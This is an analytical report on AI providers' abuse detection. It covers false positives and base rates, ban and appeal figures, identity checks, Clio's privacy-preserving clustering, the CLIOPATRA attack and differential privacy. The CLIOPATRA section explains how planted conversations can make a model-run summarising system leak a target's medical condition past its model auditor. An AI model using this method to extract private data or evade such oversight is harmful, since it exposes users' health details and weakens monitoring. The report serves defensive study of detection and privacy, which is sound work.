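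Tips from other companies could help a provider estimate what share of campaigns it misses. Suppose these companies report 20 campaigns, and the provider was already investigating 12 of them. That suggests it catches about 60% of the kind of campaigns that other companies notice. The estimate wouldn't apply to a malware developer who never posts anything in public, and it would be too high if the provider and the other companies tend to notice the same conspicuous cases.

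A low figure might encourage some operators to attempt a campaign, but they wouldn't learn from it what to change. Facebook's engineers have already published the precision of their account classifier in live use and an estimate of how much abuse remained on the site.

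## How many innocent accounts would a detector flag?

More than 97% of the accounts that Facebook's classifier flagged in live use were abusive, but abuse was common there. Without the classifier, about one active account in twenty would have been abusive. If campaigns control a much smaller share of an AI provider's accounts (a lower *base rate*), a detector of the same quality will flag mostly innocent accounts.

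### Bayes' rule

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to campaigns. Its detector flags 90% of the campaign accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate). That comes to 9,000 campaign accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. The detector's *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, is 9,000 / 109,000, or about 8%.

Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for any numbers:

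precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, d is the share of campaign accounts the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. The table changes one number at a time.

| Campaign accounts | Share caught | False-positive rate | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9% |
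| 10,000 | 90% | 0.001% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 100,000 | 47% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a hundredth of its value raises precision to 90%, while catching every campaign account hardly improves it. Precision also depends heavily on how common campaigns are, which the published threat reports don't include. A detector that caught half of the abusive accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of about 96% on Facebook and 5% at this provider.

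Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site whose machines write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two attempted break-ins that leave traces in ten records each. If the software catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the 20 at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. But if it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of its alarms are real, even when it catches all 20.

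Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device entirely by the time half its alarms are false. At a precision of 8%, a provider's reviewers would find about eleven innocent accounts for every guilty one, and might well start dismissing cases without reading them properly.

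A false-positive rate as low as 0.001% is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the provider would have to test the detector on about 300,000 accounts it knew to be innocent and get no false alarms. The test would also need to include accounts used by offices, school classes and automated software, or the detector would seem more accurate than it is. Having staff check a random sample of flagged accounts is more practical, and it measures precision directly.

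The false-positive rate also applies each time the detector runs. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts each week, and its errors were independent from week to week, it would flag about 5% of them at least once in a year. In practice, the same unusual customers probably trigger it repeatedly, so it would flag fewer people in total but flag each of them more often.

### Adding up several signals

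No single signal is likely to be accurate enough, so providers have to combine several. This is easier with odds than with percentages. In the example, the odds that a random account belongs to a campaign are about 1 to 10,000. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which here compares campaign accounts with innocent ones. With logarithms, the analyst can add instead:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + …

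In base 10, an account starts with a score of −4. Suppose the ratio is 100 for sharing a network address with many other accounts, 10 for keeping the same hours as those accounts, and 100 for sending the same template. An account with all three signals gains 2 + 1 + 2 and ends with a score of +1. The odds are then 10 to 1 that it belongs to a campaign, a probability of 91%.

Adding the full weights is correct only if the signals are independent among innocent accounts, and also among campaign accounts. They aren't independent in an insurance office, where the staff share an address because they work in one building, keep the same hours because the building opens at nine, and use the same template because their employer gave it to them. The full weights would count their shared workplace three times. Once the analyst has counted the address, the hours may add nothing and the template may only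 double the odds. The score is then −4 + 2 + 0 + 0.3 = −1.7, a probability of 2%.

If 100,000 of the provider's accounts belong to such offices, this mistake alone would flag as many innocent accounts as the detector in the first example. The provider can reduce the problem by estimating all the weights together from accounts that staff have labelled. *Logistic regression*, a standard method for this, gives less weight to signals that mostly repeat each other. It can correct the mistake for offices only if the labelled accounts include some from honest offices. The provider should then check the scores against the results of investigations. Of the accounts scored at 91%, about 91% should turn out to belong to campaigns.

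### Judging clusters before accounts

A provider can also test whole clusters of accounts. Suppose the 10,000 campaign accounts form 100 clusters of 100, and the provider's grouping method also finds 50,000 innocent clusters of the same size. About one cluster in 500 then belongs to a campaign, compared with one account in 10,000. A test that catches 90% of campaign clusters and flags 0.1% of innocent ones will flag 90 campaign clusters and 50 innocent ones, a precision of 64%. Those 50 clusters contain 5,000 innocent accounts, compared with the 100,000 flagged when accounts are tested individually.

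Staff can also examine 140 clusters carefully, whereas checking 109,000 accounts at ten minutes each would take nine people a year.

The improvement depends on the cluster test being as accurate as the account test. This may be hard to achieve because an honest office looks much more like a campaign than a random account does. In the one-day EvilCohort test on webmail accounts, 48 of the 116 clusters were false alarms. Testing clusters also misses operators whose accounts the provider cannot link.

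A wrong decision about a cluster affects everyone in it. If one of the 50 innocent groups is a university with 20,000 students, the detector flags about 25,000 innocent accounts instead of 5,000, although its precision for clusters is still 64%. A provider therefore needs to count the people affected as well as the clusters.

In April 2026, Anthropic locked more than 60 employees of Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, out of Claude in a single decision. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that the firm relied on Claude's integrations and conversation histories for its daily work. Anthropic did not say in its email which rule the firm had supposedly broken. Belo got its access back after 15 hours, and the only explanation was that the ban had been a false positive. Nothing published shows what triggered the ban, so the case illustrates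 the harm a wrong decision about a group can do, but it may not be an example of a cluster detector failing.

### What Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged

Classifiers that judge the text of conversations also make mistakes, and Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for them. Claude scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low scores were probably false alarms.

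This is how the researchers identified the false alarms about résumés, security-related programming and Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and others about choosing a profile picture. They suggest the classifiers reacted to the personal details in résumés, which also appear in forbidden requests to track or target people. A classifier that doesn't recognise the game may mislabel armour, hit points and fire damage as talk of violence.

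The comparison also showed that the classifiers missed some violations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

The researchers treated Claude's score as correct, so their method cannot find errors that Claude and the classifiers both make. They list the kinds of content wrongly flagged but give no overall false-alarm rate. The list does show that the errors follow patterns. A career adviser who edits résumés all day may trigger the same error dozens of times, and would look like a repeat offender in any system that counts flags per account. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings, and may close the account after repeated misuse.

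### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes the most direct evidence of mistakes. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the number reported for the previous six months. The table also includes the second half of 2024, from an early edition (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
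| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Users banned by Anthropic appealed about as often in 2026 as before, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have wrongly banned more people, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned people for different reasons. These figures cover every kind of ban, including bans for using Claude from an unsupported region, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the banned accounts belonged to coordinated campaigns.

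The share of bans that were mistakes is probably higher than 0.4% (42,000 out of 11.4 million), because many innocent people never appeal. They may not know that they can, or may switch to another provider. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes, but that estimate is probably too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

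Even these two figures are not firm limits. A reviewer may restore an account that broke the rules because its operator gave a convincing false explanation or because the violation was minor, and may reject an innocent person's appeal after being misled by the same evidence that led to the ban. Mass-registered accounts make the percentages even harder to interpret. If an operator abandons 10,000 banned accounts without appealing, the share of bans that Anthropic reverses falls, even though just as many honest customers have been banned.

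The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that a detector flags, so calculating it requires the total number of innocent accounts as well as an accurate count of wrongful bans. If a provider had 100 million innocent accounts and wrongly banned 42,000 of them, the rate would be 0.042%.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests and child-safety reports, but not bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's 2024 report on its moderation under the European Union's Digital Services Act has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", but it gives no rate for account bans. According to that section, human reviewers typically check the individual violations that can lead to a ban. For 2025, OpenAI put its figures in separate templates. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI recorded warnings to users as suspensions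 of service, so the suspension count is higher than the number of people locked out.

YouTube is the closest comparison for Google. Maynard analysed the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the moderation decisions that users complained about, TikTok 46.2%, and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 93.5%. Most of these complaints probably concerned posts and products, not accounts. The rates vary so widely that they seem to depend as much on a company's business and review process as on the accuracy of its detectors.

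Users can take a rejected complaint to an independent outside body, and these bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 disputes against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) reports that more than three quarters of its 1,500 decisions overturned the platform's. But users submitted only about one dispute to outside bodies for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves, and people with strong cases are more likely to submit one.

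Better figures for ChatGPT may come from regulators. In 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, which means it must undergo independent audits every year, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

### Mass suspensions in 2026

OpenAI wrongly suspended an unknown number of accounts on 5 June 2026, which it attributed on its status page to "an issue". The incident lasted 16 hours and 50 minutes, according to *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a record by Pingoru, a service that monitors status pages. OpenAI did not describe the issue, which could have been a bad detection rule or an ordinary software fault.

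In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) claimed that after the suspensions, people who waited got their accounts back, while those who had appealed at once received a final rejection that nobody could reverse. OpenAI's support staff replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the ban, but support confirmed that it could not reopen a final decision. If a provider restores accounts in bulk without waiting for appeals, the mistaken suspensions it reverses may also be missing from any count of successful appeals.

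Later that month, people on the same forum reported a second wave of wrongful bans that began on 25 June (*Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*). On that date, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) acknowledged only a billing problem. Complaints like these are weak evidence on their own, because the operator of a banned campaign can also post them.

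A dispute at Google shows that people can disagree about what counts as a false positive. In February 2026, Google cut off some users of Antigravity, its AI coding tool. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* reported that these users had connected Antigravity to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and that Google said the extra traffic had overwhelmed the system for other users. Google staff later announced an automated "unban" for all affected accounts.

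In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a user named vrbarros first blamed the suspension on running several chat sessions at once, then on a browser extension that showed the remaining usage quota. Google's staff replied that its systems had flagged the account accurately because the rules forbid third-party tools. The flag was correct under that rule, but it would have been a false positive for a detector meant to find malicious operators.

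### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

A provider doesn't have to choose between banning an account and ignoring it.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | What an operator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch more closely | Some privacy, if staff read conversations | Nothing at first |
| Slow down | Time, and perhaps an automated job that fails | Speed |
| Ask for identity | Privacy, and access if the check fails | Accounts without a convincing identity |
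| Restrict risky functions | The ability to do certain work | The most harmful uses |
| Ban | All access, and perhaps a service for customers | The account, until a new one replaces it |

Let p be the probability that a flagged account belongs to a campaign, B the harm that a response prevents if it does, and C the cost to the user if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

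p > C / (B + C).

Suppose banning a guilty account prevents 100 units of harm and banning an innocent one causes 100 units. A ban is then worthwhile only if the account is more than 50% likely to be guilty. If slowing down a guilty account prevents 20 units and slowing down an innocent one causes 1, slowing is worthwhile above about 5%. At a precision of 8%, the provider should therefore slow the flagged accounts down but not ban them. These numbers are invented, and a real provider would find it hard to measure the harm prevented or caused, but a milder response can be right when a ban would be wrong.

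OpenAI responds in steps to suspected hacking through Codex, its coding agent. Vaughan (2026), in the software blog *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that classifiers send a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. After repeated flags, OpenAI may send all of the account's requests to the weaker model until the restriction lifts or the user joins its "trusted access" programme, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as based on identity and trust. A wrongly flagged user therefore gets worse answers at first, and a security professional can fix this by joining the programme.

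### An identity check is a second test

Asking flagged users for identity documents also produces errors. Suppose the provider in the first example asks all 109,000 flagged users to verify their identity. Of the 100,000 innocent users, 5% fail because they have no accepted document, can't get the camera to work, or refuse. Of the 9,000 campaign accounts, 80% fail, and 20% pass with a bought or borrowed identity. The failures consist of 7,200 campaign accounts and 5,000 innocent ones, so precision rises from 8% to 59%.

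That is a large improvement, but banning everyone who failed would still lock out 5,000 innocent people. The 1,800 campaign accounts that passed might also get less scrutiny from then on.

The 5% failure rate may be too low for people a detector has already flagged. Someone who lives abroad and uses a VPN is more likely than average to trigger the detector, and also more likely to hold a document that the provider doesn't accept. If 20% of the innocent users fail, 20,000 of them lose access and precision is only 26%.

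An identity document can also reveal information that the check was not meant to assess, such as nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) reported complaints from people who had verified themselves with Russian documents and then lost their accounts. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

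An Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November bases access to Claude on where a user is and who owns the user's company (*EconoTimes' Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*). Some Chinese passport holders said Anthropic closed their accounts after verification, while others said they could still use Claude. A passport shows citizenship, which doesn't reliably show where someone lives.

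### Who bears the errors

An average false-positive rate can hide much higher rates for particular groups. Suppose 100,000 of the 100 million accounts belong to security researchers, and the detector flags 20% of them. Security researchers are 0.1% of users but make up 20,000 of the 100,000 false alarms.

Security researchers have reason to expect false flags. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists defensive tasks that triggered OpenAI's warnings, such as assessing a publicly known software flaw and writing a program to test code with unusual inputs. An attacker might ask for help with the same tasks. Clio's finding about security-related programming questions shows that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

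A VPN can make an honest customer appear to be in an unsupported location, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from such a location among the reasons for a ban. A VPN also puts the customer on the same network addresses as many strangers. People on campus and office networks share addresses too, without choosing to.

A provider can check for these differences by measuring precision separately for each group. It can also reduce the harm from wrongful bans. For example, Anthropic lets people whose consumer accounts it has banned for usage violations log in to export their data, so a wrongly banned user need not lose years of conversations.

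### Acting early or waiting

Some campaigns do their damage before an investigator can confirm them. In one break-in Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers started stealing data in bulk within hours of getting in. A provider that waited a day for better evidence would have acted too late to prevent either.

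Waiting does improve the evidence. In the first example, a flagged account has an 8% chance of belonging to a campaign. If each further day of observation tripled the odds, the chance would rise to 71% after three days. The provider might also find more of the operator's accounts in that time. An early ban would warn the operator before the provider had found them.

Three more days of distillation at Alibaba's peak rate would yield about 9 million more exchanges for training. That is a serious loss, but it builds up gradually. A propaganda account that hardly anyone reads does little harm in three days. Waiting is therefore much easier to justify for distillation and most propaganda than for an attack on a company's computers.

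When an attack seems to be in progress, the provider can block the dangerous function immediately and decide about a ban later. If the attacker is using a stolen API key, the account's owner is also a victim and needs a warning and a new key instead of a ban.

This works only if someone reviews the block quickly. Belo waited 15 hours, and its case had attracted wide publicity. Tom's Hardware found many users on X and elsewhere who said they had been filling in the same appeal form for months without success.

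## What can privacy-protecting summaries of conversations reveal?

To check whether a flagged account belongs to a campaign, analysts usually have to look at what its user asked. But people tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and unreleased products, and staff could not read millions of conversations a day. Several providers have therefore built systems that sort conversations into groups and show analysts a description of each group. An analyst might learn that users asked for search-engine keywords in 4,000 conversations, without seeing any of those conversations or knowing who the users were.

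Privacy-protecting summaries are enough for publishing statistics, but to ban a campaign, an investigator has to know which accounts belong to it. Anthropic therefore uses a less private version of its system, Clio, for safety work than for published research.

### Clio's four privacy layers

In the research version, Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection:

1. **Conversation summaries.** A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
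2. **Minimum sizes.** Clio discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. **Cluster descriptions.** The model that writes each cluster's title and description also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. **A final audit.** A model rates each description from 1 (could identify one person or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. A score of 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, is acceptable.

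"Private" covers small groups as well as individuals, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers by having a model rate 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries produced by the first layer. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

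The rating model correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test examples. This is good evidence that private details rarely appear in the summaries by accident, but nobody in the test was trying to extract them. Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are difficult to give for free-form descriptions.

### What the summaries leave out

The minimum cluster sizes protect individuals, but they also hide small campaigns. If a cluster needed at least 50 accounts, a scam run from 40 accounts would not get its own cluster, and neither would one person asking for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to report, so the 40 accounts might be included in a broader group such as "write affectionate messages", where nobody would notice them.

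Sampling hides larger campaigns too. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, or one in 400, and a cluster needs at least 50 conversations. A campaign would then have to produce about 20,000 conversations before an analyst could expect 50 of them in the sample.

The summaries also lose details that could identify a campaign. Clio's instructions exclude names, so a request to "write posts attacking this politician under this hashtag" might be summarised as "the user asked for posts criticising a politician", which would also describe requests from many sincere users. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may hide important clusters, including some about public figures or organisations.

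Clusters are also unreliable for measuring changes in use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A cluster may grow from one week to the next only because the model worded its summaries differently. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead to measure how common something is.

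The descriptions can exaggerate misuse as well. Clio's instructions encourage clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, it may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". An analyst who read only the cluster titles could overestimate how many users were breaking the rules.

### The version used for enforcement

The table compares the two versions of Clio as Tamkin and colleagues described them in 2024.

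| | Research | Safety work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small clusters | Clio discards them | Clio keeps them |
| Final audit of descriptions | Yes | No |
| Links to individual accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Researchers, and the public if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorised staff |
| Conversations covered | Consumer chats | Consumer chats and some API traffic |

Anthropic's reason for the difference is that it wants to find and act against accounts that break its rules. It could not do this if Clio discarded small groups and hid who belonged to the large ones. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also tells users that safety work involves "a different version of Clio".

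In safety work, privacy therefore depends much more on who can see the results. Designated staff can also read, in a secure environment, conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged as violations. Because the safety results can identify accounts, leaking or misusing them could do much more damage than leaking or misusing the research results.

Both versions exclude some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention, so a campaign run through one of those organisations would not appear in either.

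The spam network, role-play accounts and resellers that Anthropic banned with Clio's help are therefore evidence for the less private version. The research version might have provided the first hint of the spam network, since a large cluster of keyword requests could have met the minimum sizes. But Anthropic would still have had to repeat the analysis with accounts attached before banning anyone. When its research finds violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

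Safety staff can also narrow a search in stages. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Many clusters were harmless, such as those explaining the political system. Staff examined suspicious clusters further, often by running Clio again, and read a limited number of conversations. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

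Anthropic's rule against automatically banning accounts because of a cluster is important because being in the same cluster doesn't prove coordination. In a manual check, Tamkin and colleagues found that an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, which would be 30 in a cluster of 1,000. Even the other 970 might come from unrelated people with the same interest.

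### CLIOPATRA

Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster protects an individual only if the other accounts belong to different people, so an operator with many accounts can undermine this protection. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could plant conversations that made Clio reveal somebody's medical history.

They used a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Most of their tests mixed 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection with invented medical conversations, which served as the targets. They assumed that the attacker could:

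- create accounts and plant conversations in the data;
- read the resulting cluster descriptions;
- find out the system's settings;
- learn the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and choose from a list of possible diseases.

The attacker could decline to answer when the descriptions revealed nothing useful. The table shows how often the attack produced an answer.

| Models running Clio | Symptoms known | Ordinary conversations | Targets with an answer |
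| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

Nearly all the answers were correct. By comparison, a model that predicted the disease from the target's age, gender and one symptom was right 22% of the time.

The 65% result came from running Clio on Alibaba's Qwen models, although Anthropic designed Clio's instructions for Claude. The success rates with Claude are a better guide to the real system, and they fell sharply as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic's 2024 study of how people use Claude covered a million conversations, ten times as many as the largest test. Still, a 2% success rate is serious for the people whose diagnoses leak.

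When Annamalai and colleagues ran the final audit on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. More than half received the top privacy score, partly because the auditor treated age, gender and a medical condition as too general to identify anyone. Together, these details can identify a person to someone who already knows a little about that person. This failure also weakens the earlier test on 5,000 conversations, because a similar model did the rating there and could have missed the same kind of leak.

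Kairouz works at Google Research, which competes with Anthropic. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes Google Research's own system, which has a formal privacy guarantee. But the tests used Clio's published instructions and mostly public data, so other researchers can check much of the work.

### Anthropic Insights and the outside audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and commented on whether their assumptions were realistic. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter restrictions on access to Clio.

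In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had let three outside groups design studies using the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the researchers only cluster descriptions and counts.

Staff first checked every cluster, and in each study they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but withheld information on how users had got around its safeguards.

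Anthropic also gave the results to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since it revealed nothing about an identifiable person or group, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. That would improve privacy but also hide larger campaigns from outside researchers.

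The audit and CLIOPATRA tested different attacks, so their findings don't conflict. The Imperial team looked for clues in finished results, while CLIOPATRA's attacker planted conversations before Clio produced its results.

Anthropic also considered planted conversations but judged the attack impractical. An outsider would not know the study's questions or dates in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, meet the minimum sizes, and pass automated and human review.

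Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the study, or someone the researcher knows, might have inside information about it. Anthropic's assessment covers an outsider who plants conversations and a malicious researcher separately, but not the two working together. Human review may not stop the attack either. When Annamalai and colleagues made the leaking descriptions look harmless, the attack still produced an answer for 25% of targets with Claude models, down from 26%.

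Random sampling is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. If a study includes one conversation in 400, it will probably miss the target's conversation. The attacker would also have to send about 400 planted conversations for each one that reached the sample. Annamalai and colleagues point out that malicious operators reportedly already send very large numbers of conversations to Claude.

But an attack on that scale would itself be a campaign, which the provider might detect from shared account details, similar prompts or timing. The safety version of Clio might also reveal the planted conversations as a cluster. To protect the target, the provider would have to find and remove these conversations before releasing the results.

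### How other providers analyse conversations

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have described similar protections for their own research. They set very different minimums for the groups they report on.

| Research on | What the analysis produces | Minimum group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Counts in fixed categories | 100 users |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shares of use in fixed categories | 5 users from 5 customer organisations |
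| Bing Copilot | Category counts and measurements such as sentence length | More than 200 users |
| Google's Gemini and AI Mode | Clusters matched to jobs and everyday activities | 10 users |

OpenAI has a model remove personal details from messages, separates the messages from their accounts, and then has classifiers sort them into fixed categories. Researchers never read the messages. Fixed categories should leak less private information than free-form descriptions, but they can't reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has made a category for.

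Microsoft's researchers also worked without reading conversations. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a system that gave people no direct access to the raw data, and privacy staff had to approve results before they left the system. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a study of Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed personal details before the data reached the researchers, who then analysed only classifier outputs and other measurements.

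Google's system goes further in separating conversations from accounts. According to *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), it removes personal details, including health information, and replaces the identifiers in its logs with new ones that cannot be linked to the old. It discards the full text of each conversation after summarising it.

These minimums count users, but one person can control several accounts. An operator with ten accounts could meet Google's minimum alone. Microsoft's requirement would be harder to meet, because the operator would need accounts at five customer organisations.

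These protections also remove evidence that investigators need. An analyst can't check whether the same operator controls several accounts without account identifiers, or match generated text to social media posts without the original wording. OpenAI did such matching when it found six of seven generated tweets on X, so its investigators must have had access to more revealing records than its researchers use.

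The research data also leaves out important kinds of ordinary use. Iscenko and colleagues did not have the content of paid API requests, and Counts and colleagues excluded educational institutions. Their results therefore can't show how often honest businesses send automated requests through Google's API, or how often students using Microsoft's system send the same prompt. A provider would need both figures to estimate how many innocent accounts a detector would flag.

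Outsiders can also do little to check what companies publish. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven collections of conversations from people who agreed to share them. These conversations can help researchers study ordinary use, but someone running a scam is unlikely to volunteer theirs.

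Anthropic's pilot let outsiders choose the questions, but they could not check Claude's answers against the original conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat first, and some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions, and the group could not read the conversations to check.

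## What can be detected under differential privacy or without stored conversations?

Clio's privacy depends largely on a model following instructions to leave out private details, and CLIOPATRA showed, using planted conversations, that the model can fail to do so. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that holds however the model behaves. It limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, so it also limits what an investigator can learn from that result about any one account. If conversations are deleted, nobody can go back to them when a suspicion arises.

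### Adding noise to a count

Suppose 1,200 accounts, including Ana's, are used to ask about router firmware on Monday. If the provider publishes the exact count, anyone who already knows about the other 1,199 can work out that Ana asked.

The provider can prevent this by adding a random whole number to the count. This number is 0 about 46% of the time, and each step away from zero divides the probability by e (about 2.72), so +1 and −1 each occur about 17% of the time. The published count is within four of the true count 99% of the time.

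The chance of publishing "1,200" is 46% if Ana asked and 17% if Ana didn't, a ratio of e. For any other published number, the ratio is either e or 1/e, so the number is only weak evidence about Ana.

Differential privacy requires this of every possible result:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E],

where M is the procedure that produces the result, D and D′ are two sets of data that differ only in one account's data, and E is any set of results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one account can change the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.1. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. Some procedures also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, on the right-hand side. Without it, the guarantee is called *pure*.

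Epsilons add up when the same account appears in several results. If the provider publishes a count every day for 30 days at ε = 1, someone who asks about routers daily has a total ε of 30, which is almost no protection. To keep the month's total at 1, the provider would have to use ε = 1/30 each day, which would raise the typical noise in each count from 1.4 accounts to about 42.

### Why private statistics can't name an account

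Suppose an analyst has a test that looks at the published figures and decides whether Dev's account was in the data. Let E be the set of figures for which the answer is yes. The test's detection rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ E], and its false-positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ E], where D′ leaves Dev out. The definition therefore gives

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

At ε = 1, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.001% detects Dev's account at most 0.0027% of the time. A more sophisticated analysis can't exceed this limit, because any calculation on the published figures is another choice of E.

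We can also write the limit as a likelihood ratio. Comparing Dev's account when it is used for a scam with the same account when it is used for homework means removing one set of data and adding another, so the ratio is at most e², or about 7.4. If the odds that an account belongs to a campaign start at 1 to 10,000, private statistics can raise them to at most 7.4 to 10,000, which is too low for any provider to justify a ban.

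A group of accounts is much easier to detect than a single account. Removing ten accounts takes ten steps, and each can change the probability by a factor of e, so together they can change it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Accounts in the group | Largest possible factor at ε = 1 | Highest detection rate at 0.001% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.15% |
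| 10 | 22,026 | 22% |
| 12 | 162,755 | No limit |

For groups of twelve or more accounts, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it rules nothing out. An analyst who knew exactly how many innocent accounts to expect would almost certainly detect a group of twenty in the noisy count.

Differentially private statistics can reveal that a large campaign exists, but a procedure that keeps differential privacy can't list the campaign's members, because it would have to name each innocent account nearly as often as a guilty one.

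An operator with thousands of accounts therefore gets far weaker protection than a person with one, which helps detection. But a company whose 5,000 employees all ask about an unreleased product gets equally weak protection for its secret. A campaign that runs on a single account, such as one using a stolen API key, gets as much protection as Ana does.

### Noise and ordinary variation

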